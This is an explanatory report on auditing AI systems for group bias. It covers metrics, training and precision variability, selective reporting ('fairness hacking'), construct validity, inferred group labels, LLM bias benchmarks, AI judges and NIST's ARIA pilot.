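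In their November 2022 slides, *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, Vemury and Howard reported that the draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 had also deprecated combined scores. For more than two groups, the draft offered the geometric-mean ratio or a Gini-based measure, applied to each type of error separately.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, whose table dates from March 2025, takes a similar approach and still labels its summary measures as drafts. For each algorithm, it lists the best and worst rates, the ratio between them, the worst rate relative to both kinds of mean, the average spread on a logarithmic scale and the Gini coefficient. For false matches, it covers every combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, and adds direct comparisons, such as between women and men. The table doesn't combine the two types of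 error into one score, because their relative importance depends heavily on the application. Testers in any field can copy this format by publishing the rate for each group, then a ratio and a difference for each type of error.

### Retraining and changes in arithmetic

Many developers retrain their models regularly, and a new version can have different gaps even if nobody changes the method. Training usually involves random choices, which a number called the seed controls. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews earlier experiments in which fairness scores varied widely when only the seed changed. In one, researchers trained the language model BERT 25 times with otherwise identical settings and found significant variation between the versions.

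Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, varied the training data instead. They drew 101 random resamples of the COMPAS data, trained a model on each, and checked how often two of the models agreed about the same person. If B₀ of B models predict "won't reoffend" and B₁ predict "will", the rate of agreement is:

1 − 2B₀B₁/[B(B−1)]

For about half the defendants in the test set, agreement was below 0.7, so at least about 18% of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, agreement was about 0.5, so the prediction was effectively a coin flip. Yet the average gaps in error rates between racial groups were fairly small. Cooper and colleagues found that results on most of the standard datasets they examined were close to fair once they accounted for this arbitrariness, before they applied any method for reducing bias.

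These results cast doubt on research that reports a gap, or a successful remedy for one, from a single trained model. A gap in a model that an employer already uses still matters, because the employer is judging applicants with that model and not with the average of 101 alternatives. A tester can report the deployed model's gap with its sampling interval, and use repeated training to judge whether the gap is likely to persist after the next update.

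Results can change even when the trained model stays the same. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the models, records and cut-offs fixed and varied how computers did the arithmetic. A faster rounding mode changed 41 of a small language model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. Only 38% of the people affected on either processor were affected on both. None of the planned, unweighted audit verdicts changed.

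Larger changes in precision mattered more. Zhang and Chu ran a 24-billion-parameter language model in FP8, an 8-bit number format that companies use to make models cheaper to run. On a task of predicting who was employed, the FP8 version selected 54% of people, compared with 45% for the original, and the gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points. An audit that tolerated a gap of up to five points would therefore fail the original but pass the FP8 version. When they made both versions select the same number of people, the FP8 version failed too.

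At the original cut-offs, every result that switched between pass and fail in the experiments had a sampling interval that included the pass mark. Testers should therefore audit the configuration the employer will run, and treat any result whose interval includes the pass mark as undecided.

### How selective reporting hides bias

Testers' own choices also affect the result. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) studied models that predict whether people on low incomes in the United States have public health insurance. They listed nine design decisions, such as how to group ages and where to set the cut-off, which gave 61,440 combinations. They separately examined choices made after training, when a tester could compare each racial group separately or combine all minorities, keep or exclude small groups, and use any of seven test populations, such as everyone or only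 residents of Los Angeles. These options alone give 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate one model with one metric, and they found that such choices could produce vastly different fairness scores.

A company could exploit this by running all 28 evaluations and publishing the best, a practice called "fairness hacking". Suppose a biased model has a 5% chance of passing any one of them. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. Real evaluations overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the published result can't tell how many others there were. A team that keeps adjusting a surprising analysis until the result looks reasonable will create the same bias, even without intending to.

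One safeguard is to choose the analysis before testing. The tester should record the metric, failure threshold, groups, exclusions, test population and method for calculating uncertainty intervals, ideally somewhere the developer can't edit. This prevents anyone from changing the analysis to get a preferred result, but it doesn't correct poor choices in the original plan.

The other safeguard is to report every variant, which Simson and colleagues call a multiverse analysis. If a tool passes in 26 of 28 evaluations, readers can check whether the two failures share a cause, such as reporting a separate result for a small group. But the count depends on which variants the tester includes, so someone could add many weak ones to make failures look rare. The two safeguards therefore work best together, as in the protocol that Zhang and Chu propose. Auditors declare the acceptable configurations,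 groups, weights and tests before scoring, then publish the range of each verdict separately from its sampling uncertainty.

### NIST's statistical model for benchmarks

Tests of language models add another source of random variation, because the questions are a sample too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes chance variation in which questions the test's makers chose.

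Keller and colleagues estimate it with a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression long established in other fields. They model each answer as depending on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treat the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. They apply this method to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

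On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two of the reasoning tasks, but answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions. These gains depend on extra assumptions, which the evaluator has to check.

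AI 800-3 concerns accuracy, so a tester who wants to measure gaps between groups has to extend it. Suppose the test asks a language model to assess job applications that are identical except for a name associated with group A or B. A suitable model would be:

log-odds of a favourable answer = a + b × group + uᵢ + vᵢ × group

Here "group" is 0 for A and 1 for B, and b is the typical gap. The term uᵢ allows some applications to be stronger than others, and vᵢ allows the gap to vary between applications. Leaving out vᵢ can make the result look far too certain. If the gap varies between applications with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a test with 100 applications has a standard error of at least 20/√100 = 2 points for the average gap over similar applications. Running each application a thousand times wouldn't bring the error below 2 points. More runs could do that only if the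 tester cared only about those 100 applications.

Measuring inconsistency still requires repeated runs. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for designing, running and reporting benchmark tests. The draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The Princeton researchers had run 14 models five times on each task, and they argued that repetition should be a basic requirement. A model that fails the same 30% of tasks every time needs a different remedy from one that fails a different 30% on each run. The comment period closed on 31 March, and no final version appears to have followed.

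*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used part of this approach on results that included BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. It fitted mixed models with a separate baseline for each prompt and corrected its main tests for multiple comparisons, but it compared conditions such as whether the model could search the web, not demographic groups. An audit of group gaps would also need matched prompts for every group and a clear definition of the wider set of prompts they represent. It should report the group gap, b, in percentage points as well as log-odds, because the same difference in log-odds is a much larger percentage-point gap near 50% than near 1%.

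## Checking that the metric captures the bias it names

A tester can estimate a gap precisely and still measure the wrong thing. In the shortlisting example, suppose managers decide who counts as suitable and overlook 50 suitable people in group B, 45 of whom the tool rejects. The recorded false negative rate is still 40/200, or 20%, the same as in group A, but the true rate is 85/250, or 34%. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around 20%.

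Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea from the social sciences to the study of AI fairness. They argue that many of the harms studied in that field come from a mismatch between a concept and the data used to measure it.

### From concept to measurement

An employer might start with the concept of "suitability", define a suitable person as someone who would do the job well after a year, and then count as suitable anyone whom a manager rates at least 4 out of 5. The definition leaves out people who need longer to learn. Using the rating assumes that managers judge both groups by the same standard. Writing down the definition lets a tester check each step separately.

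Fairness needs a definition too. Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested", meaning that people have different, sometimes conflicting, ideas of it. They argue that disputes over fairness metrics, like the one about COMPAS, are partly about values. They say people should debate those values openly because those most affected may not be able to follow the formulas.

A measurement also has to be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives a similar result. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teaching ability rarely changes that much in a year, so the scores were probably measuring something else. An employer could test the reliability of its ratings by asking managers to rate the same work twice, without showing them their earlier ratings.

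For validity, Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence. The table turns each into a check on the managers' ratings.

| Kind of validity | Check |
|---|---|
| Face | Ask someone who knows the job whether a sample of the ratings looks plausible. |
| Content | List what the job requires, then look for anything the ratings leave out or wrongly include. |
| Convergent | Compare the ratings with a measure that already has good evidence behind it, such as a work-sample test. |
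| Discriminant | Check whether the ratings follow something they shouldn't, such as accent. |
| Predictive | Check whether the ratings predict related facts that managers didn't use, such as later sales. |
| Hypothesis | Check whether the ratings support a well-established finding, such as a benefit from training. |
| Consequential | Find out what changes once the employer uses the ratings, including who loses out. |

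Validity is a matter of degree, so a tool doesn't simply pass or fail these checks. Two measures can also agree because they share a flaw. For example, COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of any other program that uses arrests as a proxy for crime. Since ratings can be valid for one group but not another, the tester should run the checks on each group separately.

### Healthcare costs as a proxy for need

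The best-known example of a bad proxy is an algorithm that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the scores, costs, diagnoses and test results of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. It compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score.

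At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Only 18% of the patients above that score were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that selecting patients by health instead would raise this share to about 47%. The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Jacobs and Wallach explain that cost reflects a patient's access to care as well as their health.

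A fairness metric that used cost as the outcome would have missed this bias. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs, so the scores would have passed a calibration check on cost. Even a tool that predicted cost perfectly would rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient who cost more. It would still satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity, because it would make no errors about cost in either group. Selection rates would have suggested that the tool favored Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample but were more likely than white patients to be above the cut-off.

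The researchers found the problem because they had health data that the algorithm wasn't trying to predict. Diagnoses are an imperfect measure too, because a doctor has to see a patient before recording a condition, so the researchers also compared test results such as blood pressure. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84%. Other testers can do the same by finding a second outcome that is closer to the concept the score is meant to measure, then comparing that outcome across groups with equal scores.

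### Group labels inferred from surnames and addresses

Testers also need to know who belongs to each group. Many organisations don't record race, and US lenders generally may not ask about it for loans other than mortgages. Auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that researchers including a team at the RAND Corporation published in 2009:

P(group | surname, district) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(district | group)

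The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the auditor rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose half the people with a certain surname belong to group A and half to group B, and an applicant with that surname lives in a district that is home to 0.5% of group A and 2% of group B. The products are 0.0025 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.2 and 0.8, so the applicant has an 80% chance of belonging to group B. The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

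If auditors put each person in the likeliest group, some of the labels will be wrong. When mislabelled people have the same results on average as the rest of their true group, these errors shrink the gap:

measured gap = true gap × (c_A + c_B − 1)

Here c_A is the share of people labelled A who actually belong to A, and c_B is the same for B. If both are 80%, the shortlisting tool's 30-point gap in selection rates is measured as 18 points, and its impact ratio as 0.59 instead of 0.4. A true gap of eight points would be measured as 4.8 points and pass a test that allows up to five.

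However, mislabelled people often differ from the rest of their group, and then labelling errors can create a gap. Suppose half of the 200 suitable applicants in group B live in districts where most people belong to B. The tool rejects 30 of them and 10 of the other half, so the group's false negative rate is 20%, as in group A. If the method labels everyone outside those districts as A, the measured rates are 30% for B and 110/600, or 18%, for A. The tester would report a gap of almost 12 points between groups whose true rates are equal.

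Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues analyse these errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), along with an alternative method that counts each person partly in every group, in proportion to the estimated probabilities. This method's estimates are still biased if members of different groups have different outcomes even when they share a surname and district. A tester can look for such errors by asking a random sample of applicants which group they belong to and comparing their answers with the estimates.

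### Language model benchmarks and realistic tasks

When a language model writes a story or a letter, there is usually no single right answer to count errors against, so developers often use standard tests with short answers. In one question from the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a man with a briefcase and a man in a wheelchair enter a lawyer's office, and the model has to say which of them couldn't understand the discussion. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. But few people would ask a model such a question in ordinary use.

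In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether such "trick tests" predict bias in realistic tasks. They used 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female. In the short tests, models completed a phrase about an occupation or worked out which of two people a pronoun referred to. In the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation for each task, and the researchers classified each text as about a man or a woman by its pronouns.

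They compared the two settings on three measures. For the written texts, p_m and p_f are the shares about men and women, while p_s and p_a are the shares that fit the occupation's stereotype and go against it:

- Neutrality is the average of |p_m − p_f| over all occupations.
- Skew is the average of p_m − p_f.
- Stereotype is the average of p_s − p_a.

A model that made every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, and followed gender stereotypes for the other occupations too, would have a skew of 0 because the male and female occupations cancel out. But it would score 1, the worst possible result, on both neutrality and stereotype.

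Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle-sized model looked least biased on all three measures in the short tests. In the realistic tasks, it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three measures on three tasks), fewer than the average of three expected from choosing a model at random. Results for four Flan-PaLM models were similar. The version published in July 2025 reports no significant correlation between standard bias metrics and metrics for longer texts.

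The results give a tester no reason to use the short tests as a proxy for bias in realistic tasks, though nine comparisons can't show that the short tests are useless. The study also used models that are now several generations old, covered only gender and occupation, and relied on prompts the researchers wrote themselves. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so even a good test of bedtime stories may reveal little about job references. Giskard, an AI testing company, makes a similar criticism of BBQ and other popular tests, and its StereoTales dataset uses open-ended stories instead. An employer's tester should go further and use the prompts that recruiters will give the model.

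### When different treatment is correct

Most bias tests for language models count any difference in how a model treats groups as a fault. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 were based on the assumption that models should treat all groups alike. They argue that a good model sometimes has to distinguish between groups. If a shop bans headwear, for example, US law may require it to make an exception for an employee's hijab but not for a baseball cap.

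Wang and colleagues created eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. The right answer treats groups differently in half the questions and alike in the other half. Four of the benchmarks concern facts, such as US law or the make-up of an occupation. The other four depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

Difference awareness is the fraction of questions of the first kind for which the model chooses the right group. Contextual awareness is A/(A + D), where A is the number of these correct choices and D is the number of times the model distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike. A model that chose the right group whenever there was one, but also singled out a group in all the remaining questions, would score 1 for difference awareness and 1,000/2,000, or 0.5, for contextual awareness.

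Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, two of the ten models tested in late 2024, scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts that told a model to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed their answer to "neither" after such a prompt.

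The benchmarks about values are open to dispute. One is about whether employers should try harder to recruit Black or white Americans into certain jobs, and a low score may reflect a different view of affirmative action. The results on factual benchmarks are harder to dismiss, although the debiasing prompts had less effect on them. A chatbot that gives every employee the same answer would pass a test that only changes the names in a prompt, but it would get the headwear question wrong. Testers should therefore include cases where the right answer differs between groups.

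### Stating which differences are unfair

To write such cases, a tester has to decide what justifies different treatment. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, divide the decision into three parts: the benefit or harm (b), the factors that can justify a difference (d), and the factors that can't (s). They adopt a principle called fair equality of chances, which requires that people who are alike in d have the same distribution of b, whatever their s:

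F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

In the shortlisting example, b is a place on the shortlist and s is the applicant's group. If d is suitability, the condition is the same as equalized odds. If the tester decides that nothing justifies a difference, the condition becomes demographic parity. Choosing between these two metrics therefore means deciding whether suitability justifies a difference.

The same formula works for text. If a model writes job references, b could be the strength of the reference, d the candidate's record and s the candidate's gender. The condition covers the whole distribution of b, so the model would fail if it gave men either glowing or dismissive references and equally qualified women lukewarm ones, even if the averages were equal.

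Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't settle disagreements about what belongs in each part, but it makes testers state their assumptions so that others can challenge them. Someone still has to judge how strong each reference is.

### AI judges as measuring instruments

Because reading thousands of references is slow, developers often have another language model score them. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted these AI judges before establishing that they were valid. The usual evidence is that a judge's scores correlate with human ratings, but those ratings may be poor, and the judge may not have had the same task as the people. In SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Later studies had AI judges score one summary at a time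 or compare two, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. Judges also confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance, so a well-written but empty reference might get a high score for content.

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 had no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban picked the papers to illustrate known problems, so this share may not apply to the whole field. For scoring bias, he proposes a minimum of 0.70 on Krippendorff's α, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance.

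A judge can pass that threshold and still create a false gap. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies to speakers of each of two dialects, and 30 in each set are poor. The judge flags all the poor replies, plus seven good replies to speakers of the second dialect. It agrees with human raters on 193 of 200 replies, and α is about 0.92, but it flags 30% of replies to speakers of the first dialect and 37% to speakers of the second. Testers should therefore compare the judge with human raters within each group as well as overall.

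Simulated users can distort results in the same way. In experiments that Caban cites, changing the language model that played the customer moved an AI agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Even perfect agreement between judges wouldn't fix this, because they would all be scoring the same unrealistic conversations.

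### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST has been testing a method that relies on people's judgements. When NIST launched its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, its *AI Evaluations* (2024) listed fairness among the qualities the programme should help organisations assess in deployed systems. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. In its three scenarios, chatbots discussed a television series without spoilers, planned meals or planned trips. NIST tested them with fixed prompts (model testing), had people try to make them break their rules (red teaming), and had people use them normally (field testing).

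The pilot's Contextual Robustness Index combines the results in what *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls a measurement tree. Expert annotators label the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers complete questionnaires. The evaluators convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. They combine the answers to each question, then the questions within each source, and then the annotators' and users' scores. They use averages for most of these steps and medians for some field-testing results. The overall score is the highest score from the three testing levels.

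For one meal planner, the red-teaming scores were 3.74 from annotators and 3.05 from users, averaging 3.39. Field testing scored 2.80 and model testing 6.30. The overall score was the highest of the three, 6.30, whereas their average would have been 4.16. The high model-testing score came from a small sample, and people using the application in the normal way gave it a much better score of 2.03. The tree shows every intermediate score, so readers can see all this.

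Greenberg and colleagues advise against using the index to rank models because it doesn't yet account for measurement uncertainty. NIST (2025) also plans to explore giving some indicators more weight than others. The pilot's score is for "validity and reliability", where validity means that an application's output met the requirements for its intended use. The score doesn't show whether the index itself is a valid measure, and Greenberg and colleagues leave formal validation of the index to future work.

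The pilot didn't measure bias between groups. According to JD Supra's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, NIST designed the index for ten dimensions, including fairness and the other characteristics in its risk framework. The pilot scored only validity and reliability. NIST told red teamers that the meal planner was a stand-in for risks "such as harmful bias", but their task was to make it suggest food that broke a user's dietary restrictions. An application could respect every allergy and still serve one demographic group worse than another. The published scores aren't broken down by group, and with only 19 field testers, a breakdown would be too imprecise to be useful.

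GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that future versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to their own tolerance for risk. On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. An organisation using this approach for a bias audit would need to recruit enough testers from each group, give them comparable tasks, and publish the annotators' and users' scores for each group.
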